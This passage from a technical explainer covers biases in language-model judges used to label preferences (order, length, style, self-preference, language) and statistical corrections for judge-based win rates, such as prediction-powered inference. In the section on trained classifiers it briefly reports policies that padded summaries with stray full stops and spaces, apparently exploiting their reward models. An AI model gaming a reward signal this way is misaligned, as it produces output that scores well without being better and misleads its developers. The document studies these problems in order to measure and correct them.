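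Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities gives 0.59 in both cases. This works only if the lean has the same strength in both orders and the interface returns precise log-probabilities. No formula helps when the judge's output doesn't depend on the content of the responses, because d is then zero and both kinds of average give 0.5, even if every reader would prefer A. An average near 0.5 can therefore mean either that the pair is close or that the judge could not compare the two responses. Some developers discard such pairs or send them to a person.

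Estimating b once for each judge and subtracting it from a single run would take fewer judge calls. *BayesJudge* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate a position term for each judge from swapped pairs of summaries. The estimate was −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative value means a lean towards the second position. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same position twice on 795 pairs, and on 794 of them it was the second.

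Such an estimate may not hold for other material. On the texts that Brocai and Becker's judges compared for readability, GPT-5.4-mini chose the first text in 97% of its flips. On student essays, it chose the first in 3%. A correction based on the readability texts would have made the bias on the essays worse.

Running both orders doubles the number of calls and, if the judge reasons before each verdict, doubles that reasoning, which is the most expensive part. A developer who only needs a win rate can instead run each pair once in a random order. The judge's bias towards one position then favours each system equally often and cancels over many prompts. Individual labels remain noisy, because the random order determines the winner of every pair whose verdict would change if the order were swapped. Training a judge to ignore order also avoids the extra call. *FairJudge* does this with examples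 in which the order, length or formatting changes but the correct verdict stays the same.

### Length

A judge has a length bias if it favours longer responses more than people do. A longer response often contains more of what the reader wanted, so p*(x) can rise with length. Removing every effect of length from the labels would then make them worse estimates of what people prefer.

A developer can correct a win rate for length with logistic regression. Lee and colleagues did this for human verdicts on summaries, and the same method works on a judge's verdicts. For each pair they took the ratio of one policy's summary length to the other's, and fitted

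P(A preferred) = sigmoid(a + c × length of A / length of B)

They then set the ratio to 1 to predict the win rate for summaries of equal length. Their policy trained on AI labels wrote summaries averaging 164 characters, compared with 132 for the policy before reinforcement learning, and people preferred its summaries 71% of the time. Controlling for length lowered this win rate to 59%. Values of about −1.83 for a and 2.19 for c would reproduce this change, giving 71% at the average ratio of 1.24 and 59% at a ratio of 1.

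For helpful dialogue, the correction was much smaller, from 63% to 61%. The method takes almost no extra work because it needs only the lengths and the verdicts already collected. As Lee and colleagues point out, it assumes that the regression has captured the relationship between length and preference. It also cannot separate padding from useful detail. If the longer summaries won partly because they covered more of the post, part of the 12-point reduction removed a real improvement.

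The regression can also measure the judge's length bias. A developer fits it once to human verdicts and once to the judge's verdicts on the same pairs, then compares the two values of c. If they are equal, the judge rewards length as much as people do, and there is no length bias to correct.

Evidence on the size of length bias in current judges is mixed. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench was below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges. They suggest that length is a much smaller problem than it was in 2023, but warn that they used only one prompt. A correlation this close to zero is also a little surprising, because even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if better answers tend to be longer.

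*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) changed the text of answers and got a very different result from Norman and colleagues' test. It recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer to be wordier, and asked the judge again. Llama-3.3-70B changed its preference to the wordier answer in 39% of pairs. The same model had a length correlation of 0.001 in Norman and colleagues' test, which also used MT-Bench.

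Both results can be right, because natural differences in length come with many other differences, which can hide an effect that appears when only the wording changes. However, 39% is probably an overestimate of the bias. Tripathi and colleagues always rewrote the losing answer, so any change in the judge's verdict on a close pair could only count as a flip towards the wordier answer. The rewriting may also have improved some answers, and there was no automatic check for this on open-ended prompts.

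### Style, and the case for scoring responses separately

Tripathi and colleagues also rewrote losing answers to sound more assertive or more flattering. They had four open judges from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families compare answers in pairs and also score each answer separately from 1 to 7. Across the three kinds of rewriting, about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with about 9% of preferences based on separate scores.

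They argue that comparing two responses directly draws a judge's attention to whatever differs between them, including tone. Their second test supports this. They wrote prompts with three formatting rules that a program can check, and compared two responses that both followed every rule. The judges had to consider only the formatting, so the correct verdict was a tie. Separate scores tied on 85 to 93% of pairs, while pairwise verdicts tied on 2 to 7%. Although the pairwise prompt included instructions to ignore length and be objective, the judges still tended to favour the rewritten responses.

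A judge that gives most responses the same score will rarely react to irrelevant differences between them, but it will also miss relevant ones, as GPT-5 did with its many tied scores in Landesberg's data. A low flip rate alone therefore does not show that scoring each response separately produces better labels.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured judges' accuracy against human labels on ordinary answers from MT-Bench and on 319 adversarial pairs, in which one response looks polished but does not follow the instruction. The table gives the results for two of the judges, which show the trade-off.

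| Method | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, adversarial | GPT-4o-mini, ordinary | GPT-4o-mini, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 52.3% | 87.8% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| Pairwise | 69.4% | 85.9% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| Separate assessments, then pairwise | 69.5% | 86.2% | 64.1% | 78.1% |

On ordinary answers, all four GPT models did better with pairwise judging, while Llama-3.1-8B did better when it scored each answer separately. On the adversarial pairs, all five models did better with separate scores. Only the ordinary set included ties, so the coarseness of separate scores probably explains part of the result on ordinary answers.

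Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse response and then chosen it anyway. This led them to the method in the table's last row. The judge assesses each response in a separate call, without seeing the other, and then compares them in a third call with both assessments in the prompt. Asking for both assessments in a single call gained almost nothing, with GPT-4o-mini reaching only 68.7% on the adversarial pairs. The method needs three calls per pair instead of one, though a developer can reuse an assessment if the same response appears in several pairs.

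Human labels also depend on whether responses are rated individually or compared in pairs, but not in the same direction. *Peering Through Preferences* found that human annotators gave denser responses higher ratings but favoured accuracy when they compared the same responses in pairs. Distraction by style is therefore not a general property of comparisons.

Pairwise judging is the better default when a strong judge labels ordinary responses. The case for assessing each response separately is stronger when a response may have been written to get a favourable verdict, as can happen when a policy is trained on the judge's verdicts, because such responses are closer to the adversarial set than to the ordinary one.

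### Text by the judge or its relatives

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour their own text. This self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's responses may simply be better, so a fair test needs an independent estimate of quality for the same pairs. Suppose a judge picks its own model's responses in 70% of pairs and people pick them in 62%. The judge picks them 8 percentage points more often than people do, but most model judges could share some of that bias. If an unrelated judge picks them in 66% of pairs, only about 4 points are specific to the model judging itself.

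*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Wataoka and others which suggests that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to the model. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, which may explain why judges favour their own responses. If so, removing the model's name from a response will not help much, because the judge reacts to the wording.

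A judge may also favour models other than itself. When a developer trains a new model on responses written by a stronger one, the new model picks up some of the stronger model's phrasing. If the stronger model then acts as judge, it may rate the new model too highly. Researchers named this effect preference leakage in 2025. It can also arise when the judge and the model under test belong to the same family, or when one is a further-trained version of the other.

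The main precaution against self-preference is to choose a judge from a different family than the models it compares and any model that generated their training data. This can rule out the most accurate judge, and it is hard to verify because developers do not always publish what they trained on. Combining judges from different companies can reduce the effect of one model's preference for itself, but not the errors the judges share. If a related judge is the only practical choice, a gold set with responses from both related and unrelated models makes it possible to measure how much the judge favors related ones.

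### Language

A judge with language bias may be less accurate in some languages, or may favour an answer because of the language it is in. Zhou and colleagues tested for both using multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. The judge compared a correct answer with an incorrect one, so any preference for a language showed up as a change in accuracy.

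When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The amount of training text does not fully explain this order, since judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese. For one judge described in detail, the gaps were smallest in mathematics and engineering and larger in subjects such as psychology and business.

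For answers in two different languages, they defined the preference for English as

accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct

A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has a 20-point preference. Most judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English. Results varied more when the question was in the other language. Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge in many languages, almost always favoured the language of the question.

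Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the judge's bias toward English answers was just a preference for familiar wording, as measured by low perplexity. For M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between preference and perplexity was only −0.3 to −0.4. When they held the difference in perplexity constant, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Familiar wording therefore explains part of the bias, and the language itself explains more.

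Most judges evaluated the pairs in both orders, so position bias does not explain these results, but GPT-5.1 evaluated the mixed-language pairs in only one order. A developer can avoid the second form of the bias by comparing responses in the same language. The first form remains, and measuring it requires a gold set for each language.

### Cycles and other contradictions

A language-model judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because it compares each pair separately. A scalar reward model can't produce such a cycle because it scores all responses on one scale.

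A cycle is not necessarily a mistake, because human preferences can also be cyclic, whether they are a majority's or one person's. For example, a reader might pick the more accurate of two summaries if the difference in accuracy is noticeable, and the shorter one otherwise. Summary A is the shortest and least accurate, C is the longest and most accurate, and B is in between. The reader prefers A to B and B to C because those differences in accuracy are too small to notice. But the difference between A and C is large enough to notice, so the reader prefers C to A.

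Strict cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, seem to be rare once a developer combines the verdicts from both presentation orders. Brocai and Becker counted a flipped verdict as a tie and then examined sets of three texts. None of their six judges produced a measurable share of strict cycles. In 4 to 29% of the sets, a judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C. A judge with limited sensitivity should produce this pattern when the differences between A and B and between B and C are too small to detect but the difference between A and C is not. Earlier work that they cite attributes 85 to 90% of transitivity violations to ties. However, Brocai and Becker's judges compared texts on a single quality, such as readability, and cycles may be more common when responses differ in several ways at once.

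When a developer ranks systems by their win rates against one baseline, non-transitive verdicts can make the ranking depend on the choice of baseline. According to Brocai and Becker's summary of a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, non-transitivity is also concentrated among close pairs, and the remedy is to compare every system with every other and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts. For ten systems, this takes 45 comparisons per prompt instead of 9, and twice as many calls if the judge sees both orders. The fitted scores always form a single ranking, so they hide any real cycle.

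Another method, TrustJudge (2025), avoids creating the ties. When the written verdicts would tie, it uses the judge's probabilities in both orders to settle the pair. In the earlier example, it would keep the 0.575 instead of recording a draw. It requires no calls beyond the second, but it needs an interface that returns log-probabilities.

A judge's verdict can also depend on whether it scores the two responses separately or compares them directly. *FairJudge* reports that, for eight existing judges, the two formats led to the same verdict between 46% and 61% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically for consistency reached 66%, so about a third of its verdicts still depended on the format. Labelling some pairs by scoring and others by comparison therefore mixes two noticeably different sets of labels.

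### Errors that trained classifiers share

A scalar reward model has no position bias because it scores each response separately. A joint pairwise classifier can have position bias and can also produce cyclic preferences.

A preference for longer responses is the error that classifiers are most likely to share with judges. A classifier learns whatever predicts its labels, and length is easy to learn if longer responses usually won. Lee and colleagues' results provide indirect evidence. They started from a policy whose summaries averaged 132 characters. Training it with a reward model built on human labels raised the average to 161, and using AI labels instead raised it to 164. Some of the extra length may have been useful, but both policies often added stray full stops or spaces at the end of a summary. Lee and colleagues suspected that the policies were exploiting the reward models, and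 removed the symbols before showing the summaries to people.

A classifier trained on a judge's labels can inherit the judge's other preferences, including those for its own phrasing or for English. Human labels avoid this problem but reflect the annotators' own tastes. A classifier trained mostly on English pairs still needs testing in other languages, even if humans labelled them. The controlled tests work on a classifier as well as on a judge. A developer can make a response wordier or translate it, then measure how much the preference probability changes.

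## Testing the judge against people and correcting win rates

A judge that is unaffected by length, order and language can still disagree with people about which response is better. To measure how often this happens, a developer needs human labels on some of the pairs that the judge labels, called the gold set. The developer can also use the gold set to correct a win rate for the judge's errors.

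### Building a gold set

The best gold set is a random sample of the pairs that the judge will label. Agreement on a public benchmark can be a poor guide, because agreement depends on the prompts and on how similar the two responses are. Filtering the sample by the judge's own behaviour is also misleading. For example, keeping only the pairs on which the judge passed the swap test will usually make the measured agreement too high for the full set, since judges flip most on close pairs. A developer can oversample a rare category, then weight each category by its share of the full set when calculating overall agreement.

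Several people should label each pair without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels. With a budget of 1,200 labels, collecting one label on each of 1,200 pairs gives the most precise estimate of how often the judge agrees with a random person. But single labels can't be used to measure how often people agree with each other, and without that figure it is hard to tell whether 75% agreement with the judge is good. Having three people label each of 400 pairs gives both estimates. A compromise is to collect one label for most pairs and several for a random subset.

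How the developer counts ties can change the measured agreement a great deal. Suppose people call 80 of 400 pairs a tie, and a judge with no tie option agrees with them on 240 of the other 320. Agreement is 75% if the developer drops the ties, 70% if each tie counts as half an agreement, and 60% if each counts as a disagreement. Any of these rules can be reasonable, but the developer should choose one before seeing the results and use the same rule to measure agreement between people.

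An agreement figure a from n pairs, with one human label or one majority label per pair, has an approximate 95% interval of

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

For 400 pairs at 75% agreement, the standard error is 0.0217, so the 95% interval is about plus or minus 4 points, from 71% to 79%. Narrowing it to plus or minus 2 points requires about 1,800 pairs. A category with only 50 pairs has an interval of about plus or minus 12 points, so a developer who wants a useful figure for each of eight categories needs far more than 400 pairs in total.

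Comparing two judges pair by pair on the same data is more precise than comparing their separate confidence intervals, because only the pairs on which exactly one judge is right affect the difference. Suppose one judge is right on 78% of 400 pairs and the other on 75%, and that the first alone is right on 36 pairs and the second alone on 24. The difference is 3 points with a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 3.0 if each judge had been tested on its own sample of 400, but it could still easily be due to chance.

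A gold set also becomes a less reliable test the more it is used to choose between prompts. If a developer tries 20 prompts on it and keeps the one with the highest agreement, that score is partly luck, so the prompt needs to be tested on pairs that weren't used to choose it.

### The human ceiling

People disagree, so no judge can match every label. If a share p of people prefer response A, a judge that picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The human ceiling is the average of this probability over all pairs. It is the highest expected agreement with single human labels that any judge can reach.

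The ceiling is usually higher than the agreement between two people, because two people can both depart from the majority, on different pairs. If two random people agree on a share h of pairs, the ceiling lies between

h and (1 + √(2h − 1)) / 2

When two people agree on 75% of pairs, the highest rate at which a judge can agree with a person is between 75% and 85%. The limit is 75% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 85% if they split in the same proportion on every pair. A judge with 78% agreement may therefore be 7 points below the limit, even though it agrees with people more often than they agree with each other.

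Filtering the pairs can also make a judge look better than people. Lee and colleagues measured their judge's 78.0% agreement with people on summaries using only pairs with confident human labels, but compared it with an estimate of 73 to 77% agreement between annotators. If people split 95 to 5 on half of the pairs and 60 to 40 on the other half, two people would agree on 90.5% of the clear pairs, 52% of the close ones and 71% overall. A judge with 78% agreement on the clear pairs would look better than people when compared with the 71%, even though people agree on 90.5% of those same pairs. The effect of Lee and colleagues' filter on human agreement is unknown.

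A fairer test gives the judge and a person the same task. The developer sets aside one annotator's labels, finds the remaining annotators' majority label for each pair, and measures how often the judge and the excluded annotator each match it. Repeating this for every annotator shows whether the judge predicts the group better than a typical member does. The test needs at least four labels per pair, because setting aside one of four leaves three, an odd number, for the majority.

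The claim that strong judges agree with people more than 80% of the time comes from MT-Bench in 2023, where GPT-4 reached 85% agreement on first-turn comparisons without ties. The six models compared ranged from LLaMA-13B, which was weak even then, to GPT-4 itself, so many of the comparisons were easy.

Agreement can be much lower when the models are close. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges against Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The paper's error rates imply that the judges agreed with the voters on 56% to 73% of pairs, depending on the judge and the opponent. Each estimate comes from fewer than 50 pairs, so it could easily be off by 13 points. Still, most of the estimates are well below the 85% of 2023, even though GPT-5.2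 is a far stronger model than the original GPT-4. This is probably because the comparisons are harder. Each pair has a single vote from a member of the public, and two voters might not agree much more often than the judge and a voter do.

### Agreement by category

A judge's overall accuracy can combine categories where it is reliable with others where it does no better than chance. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found this in *HRLAIF*, where they used gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to label responses in Chinese and English. They had the judge reason before scoring, showed it each pair in both orders, and averaged the two scores to get its verdict. Human evaluators then checked 500 pairs from each main category, leaving out ties.

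| Category | Judge alone | Judge with answer checking |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78.05% | 78.05% |
| Mathematics | 55.55% | 80.0% |
| Multiple choice | 48.13% | 82.21% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 56.60% | 56.60% |
| All | 58.60% | 68.35% |

The judge did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions. According to Li and colleagues, it tended to reward detail and an appealing style instead of correctness, partly because it could not always solve the problem itself.

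To fix this, they gave the judge the standard answer for the two categories that had one. The judge first checked whether each response matched it, and every correct response ranked above every incorrect one. It compared reasoning only among correct responses, and pairs of incorrect responses counted as ties. This raised the cost of labelling a prompt with nine responses only from 0.32 to 0.35 yuan. A developer who saw only the original 58.6% might have replaced the judge for every category, even though it already did well on open questions and needed only an answer key for two others.

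Current judges make fewer mistakes on questions with correct answers, but averages still hide large differences between items. The judges in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* were about 96% accurate overall but about 62% accurate on ambiguous items. Sorting a gold set by how much people disagree can therefore be as informative as sorting it by subject. It also helps explain low scores, because disagreement between people limits how well any judge can match their labels, and 62% agreement on such pairs may be the highest achievable.

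### Panels of judges

Adding more judges and taking a majority vote can improve on a poor judge, but only if the judges make different errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how close real panels come to independence. The panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Three datasets tested inference in everyday language. In MNLI and SNLI, judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, while in AlphaNLI they decide which of two hypotheses is correct. Each item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. He sampled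 1,000 items per dataset, drawn equally from the thirds with the lowest, middle and highest human disagreement. Another 1,000 pairs came from RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

For every two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges fail on exactly the same items. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the formula for the effective number of independent votes is

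effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The last column of the table gives the accuracy Kohli's simulation predicted for judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
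|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. On MNLI, the errors of two judges correlated at about 0.44 when they came from the same model family and 0.39 when they came from different families. The pair with the most correlated errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking for a chain of thought made the judges' errors slightly more alike. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes themselves, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted for judges with independent errors.

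Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the MNLI items, they were wrong 9% of the time. If their errors were independent, all nine would almost never be wrong on the same item. A developer who treats unanimity as proof of a correct label, and sends only disputed pairs to people, will miss these errors.

The comparison with the best single judge favours that judge somewhat, because identifying it required the correct answers. A developer who has a gold set can use it to look for the best judge. Without one, a panel is a reasonable way to avoid relying on a bad judge, and Kohli cites a 2024 study in which panels of smaller models did better than single large judges. A small panel may be enough, since five judges provided 90% of the effective votes that nine did on MNLI.

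### Correcting a win rate

You can't tell from a judge's agreement rate which system its errors favour. Suppose people prefer two systems equally often. One judge agrees with them on 75% of pairs, whichever system they preferred. Another agrees on 95% of the pairs where people preferred the first system and 55% of those where they preferred the second. Both judges have 75% agreement, but the first system's win rate is 50% under the first judge and 70% under the second.

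Two quantities describe these errors. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge picks the first system when people prefer it, and specificity is the probability that the judge picks the second system when people prefer that one. If people prefer the first system at a true rate θ, the judge's observed rate p has two parts, the wins it correctly gives to the first system and those it wrongly takes from the second:

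p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.70 and an observed win rate of 55%, the corrected rate is (0.55 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.50, or 50%. The same result can be checked by counting pairs. If people prefer each system on 500 of 1,000 pairs, the judge picks the first system on 400 of the 500 pairs where people preferred it and on 150 of the 500 where they didn't. That gives the first system 550 wins, so its apparent lead comes entirely from the judge's errors.

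This judge also makes real differences look smaller. When the first system's true win rate rises from 50% to 60%, the observed rate rises only from 55% to 60%. At 60%, the two kinds of error cancel, so the observed rate is correct. Above 60%, the judge understates the first system's win rate.

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied it to language-model judges and added a confidence interval. They tested both on Chatbot Arena votes for six older models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used 10% of the pairs as the gold set and repeated the random split 100 times. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of splits.

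Removing the bias has a price. The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the gold set, and the division by sensitivity + specificity − 1 enlarges every error in those estimates. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p) / n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where n is the number of pairs with only a judge label, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of gold pairs on which people preferred the first and second system. In the example, with 10,000 judged pairs and 400 gold pairs divided equally, the 95% interval is plus or minus 8.7 points. The 400 human labels alone would give an unbiased win rate with an interval of plus or minus 4.9 points. Running the judge on more pairs hardly helps, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the gold set.

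The correction does better than the human labels alone only when the judge is accurate enough. If the true rate is near 50% and the number of judged pairs is unlimited, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85%. At 90%, the correction does better for any true rate between about 17% and 83%. But when two people agree on no more than 75% of pairs, the human ceiling for agreement with single labels is at most 85%, so a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity cannot pass the threshold even if it always picks the majority's choice.

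Lee, Zeng and colleagues placed seven judges on this scale. None was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The correction can use a gold set from older data even if the true win rate differs in the new pairs, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. That condition is hard to meet. Chen, Lu and colleagues estimated GPT-4o-mini's specificity at 0.74 for comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 for comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B, a larger difference than small samples would usually produce. If error rates depend this much on the opponent, every pair of systems needs its own gold labels.

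### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects a win rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos and others introduced it in 2023 as a general way to combine a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. For a win rate, it has three steps.

1. The judge labels a large set of pairs, and the developer calculates the first system's win rate, say 55%.
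2. On the gold set, the developer compares the judge's win rate with the human one. If the judge gives the first system 56% and people give it 51%, the judge is 5 points too high.
3. The developer subtracts this error from the first figure, which gives 50%.

If the gold set is a random sample of the same pairs, the estimate is unbiased even when the judge is poor. A poor judge only makes it less precise, because the average error in the second step is harder to measure. When the true win rate is near 50%, the method improves on human labels alone only if the judge agrees with people on more than about 75% of pairs.

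A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ to the judge's contribution:

estimate = human rate on the gold set + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the gold set)

The term in brackets indicates whether the gold pairs happen to be unusually favourable to one system. If the judge gives the first system 56% on the gold set and 55% on the large set, the human rate is probably a little too high as well. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value is

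λ = n / (n + m) × covariance of the human and judge labels / variance of the judge labels

where m is the size of the gold set. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to people's gets a weight of 0, so with enough data the refined method should never do worse than human labels alone.

The next table shows the results of the variance formulas for 400 gold pairs and 10,000 judged pairs when the true win rate is 50%. The first judge has the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.70 used above, and the second has 0.90 for both.

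| Method | 95% interval, first judge | 95% interval, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 4.9 points | ± 4.9 points |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | ± 8.7 points | ± 3.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 5.0 points | ± 3.3 points |
| PPI++ | ± 4.3 points | ± 3.0 points |

PPI++ makes 400 human labels worth about 530 with the first judge and about 1,040 with the second. The second gain may be hard to achieve. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no correction can save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

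Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that the original version of prediction-powered inference has lower variance in large samples than the sensitivity-specificity correction whenever the judge is imperfect but better than chance. With yes-or-no labels, PPI++ also reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. They then tested the methods on the three Chatbot Arena match-ups described above, using 1,000 random splits with 10% of the votes as the gold set in each. Each method produced 90% intervals, which should contain the true win rate in about 90% of splits.

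The judges' uncorrected win rates were unreliable. Their intervals almost always contained the true rate in some cases, because the errors happened to cancel, and never did in others. Intervals from the sensitivity-specificity correction always contained the true rate, but they averaged 76 to 96 points wide on a 100-point scale, which made them almost uninformative. Intervals from the original prediction-powered method were 35 to 44 points wide. PPI++ and two other methods that are equivalent to it in large samples did best, with intervals 27 to 30 points wide and coverage close to the intended level.

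The gold sets had only 41 to 49 votes. A standard 90% interval from that many human votes alone is about 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the best corrected interval. The experiment shows that PPI++ is the best of these corrections, but it gives no evidence that the judges were worth using in these match-ups. In theory PPI++ should do at least as well as human labels alone, and the small shortfall may come from estimating λ and the variance from so few votes.

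In a larger test, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) found modest gains. Their paper, *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, estimated Bradley-Terry scores for the 20 most compared models on Chatbot Arena, with Llama-3-8B as the judge. With fewer than 500 human labels, the methods that used the judge were unstable. From 500 labels they could match or slightly beat human labels alone, and at 2,000 the gain was equivalent to having 11% more human labels. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, using PPI++ was equivalent to having about 10% more human labels at 100 labels and 7% more at 500, while the original method was worse than human labels alone throughout. Both judges are old, and a more accurate one should save more human labels.

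Vadlamani and colleagues also used the gold labels to adjust the judge's predictions before applying the correction. Using the same labels for both creates bias, because the adjusted judge looks too accurate on the pairs used to adjust it. They avoided this by splitting the gold set into parts and testing the judge on each part after adjusting it only on the others. On MT-Bench with 100 labels, the best version of this method raised the gain from 10% to 15%.

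Which correction to use depends mainly on where the gold set comes from. PPI++ is better when people can label a random sample of the current pairs. The sensitivity-specificity correction makes more sense when the gold set is old and the true win rate may have changed, because such a change biases both versions of prediction-powered inference. In a simulation by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, the true rate was 50% in the new data and between 25% and 75% in the gold set. The sensitivity-specificity correction was unbiased at every rate, while the original prediction-powered method was correct only when the two rates were equal.

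### Rankings from many judges and few people

Ranking 20 models requires estimating 19 differences in score, and a few hundred human comparisons may not be enough. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, used judges to reduce what the human labels have to determine. Their method first gives each judge its own score for every model and its own lean b towards the first position:

P(judge prefers model i to model j, with i shown first) = sigmoid(score of i − score of j + b)

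When model j comes first, b changes sign. Estimating b as part of the statistical model separates the judge's position bias from its preferences, even if one model appeared first more often than the other.

The second step finds the scores that the judges have in common. The third fits these consensus scores to the human comparisons. In the simplest version, called DIAL-Anc, the human score of each model is a constant c times its consensus score, and the human comparisons determine only c. This is efficient, but a positive c only stretches or shrinks the gaps between models, so their order still comes entirely from the judges, and DIAL-Anc will overrate a wordy model if every judge does.

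The adaptive version, DIAL-Ada, also uses the human comparisons to adjust the consensus scores. It sets the judges' weight by estimating how well each setting would predict a human comparison left out of the fit. The settings range from ignoring the judges to reproducing DIAL-Anc.

According to the theory behind this choice, the best weight depends on the number of human labels. With 20 models and m human comparisons, the expected excess loss from random error is about 19/(2m) for a fit to human data alone and 1/(2m) for DIAL-Anc. DIAL-Anc also has a fixed loss if the judges' consensus differs from people's preferences. At 800 comparisons, DIAL-Anc has the lower expected loss if that fixed loss is below 9/800, or about 0.011 per comparison in units of log loss. At 8,000 the limit is ten times lower, so a consensus that reduces the expected loss at 800 comparisons can increase it at 8,000.

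Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks, Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, with every pair judged in both orders. They compared each method's ranking of the models with a ranking from separate human votes, using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. On Chatbot Arena, with 20 models, the rankings from both versions of DIAL agreed well with the human ranking even with few human labels. With fewer than 800 comparisons, the fit to human data alone sometimes had no solution, because a model that wins or loses all its comparisons has no finite Bradley-Terry score.

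With the judges limited to 2,000 judgments in total, DIAL-Anc barely improved as human labels increased, while DIAL-Ada moved closer to the human ranking. DIAL-Ada also still performed well with nearly all pairs shown in a single order and eight artificial judges added that chose only by position. A simpler method, which ranks the models from human comparisons and then adjusts the judges' consensus scores to fit that ranking, stayed within 0.013 of DIAL-Ada's τ once there was enough human data to use it. DIAL therefore helps mainly when human data is scarce. Its single set of human scores averages over everyone, and the calibration failed for some subgroups of the data, so a ranking for one group of users still needs comparisons from that group.

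## Calibrating the judge's probabilities

Corrections for win rates fix an average over many pairs, but a developer who wants soft labels, or wants to know whether to trust one verdict, needs a good probability for each pair. A judge can pick winners well and still give poor probabilities, because accuracy depends only on whether each probability is above or below 0.5.

### How overconfident judges are

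*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four open judges on 2,000 pairs each from MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with human preferences in 73.1% of pairs, but its token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.239. This error measures the gap between the probability the judge gave its verdicts and the share of verdicts that were right.

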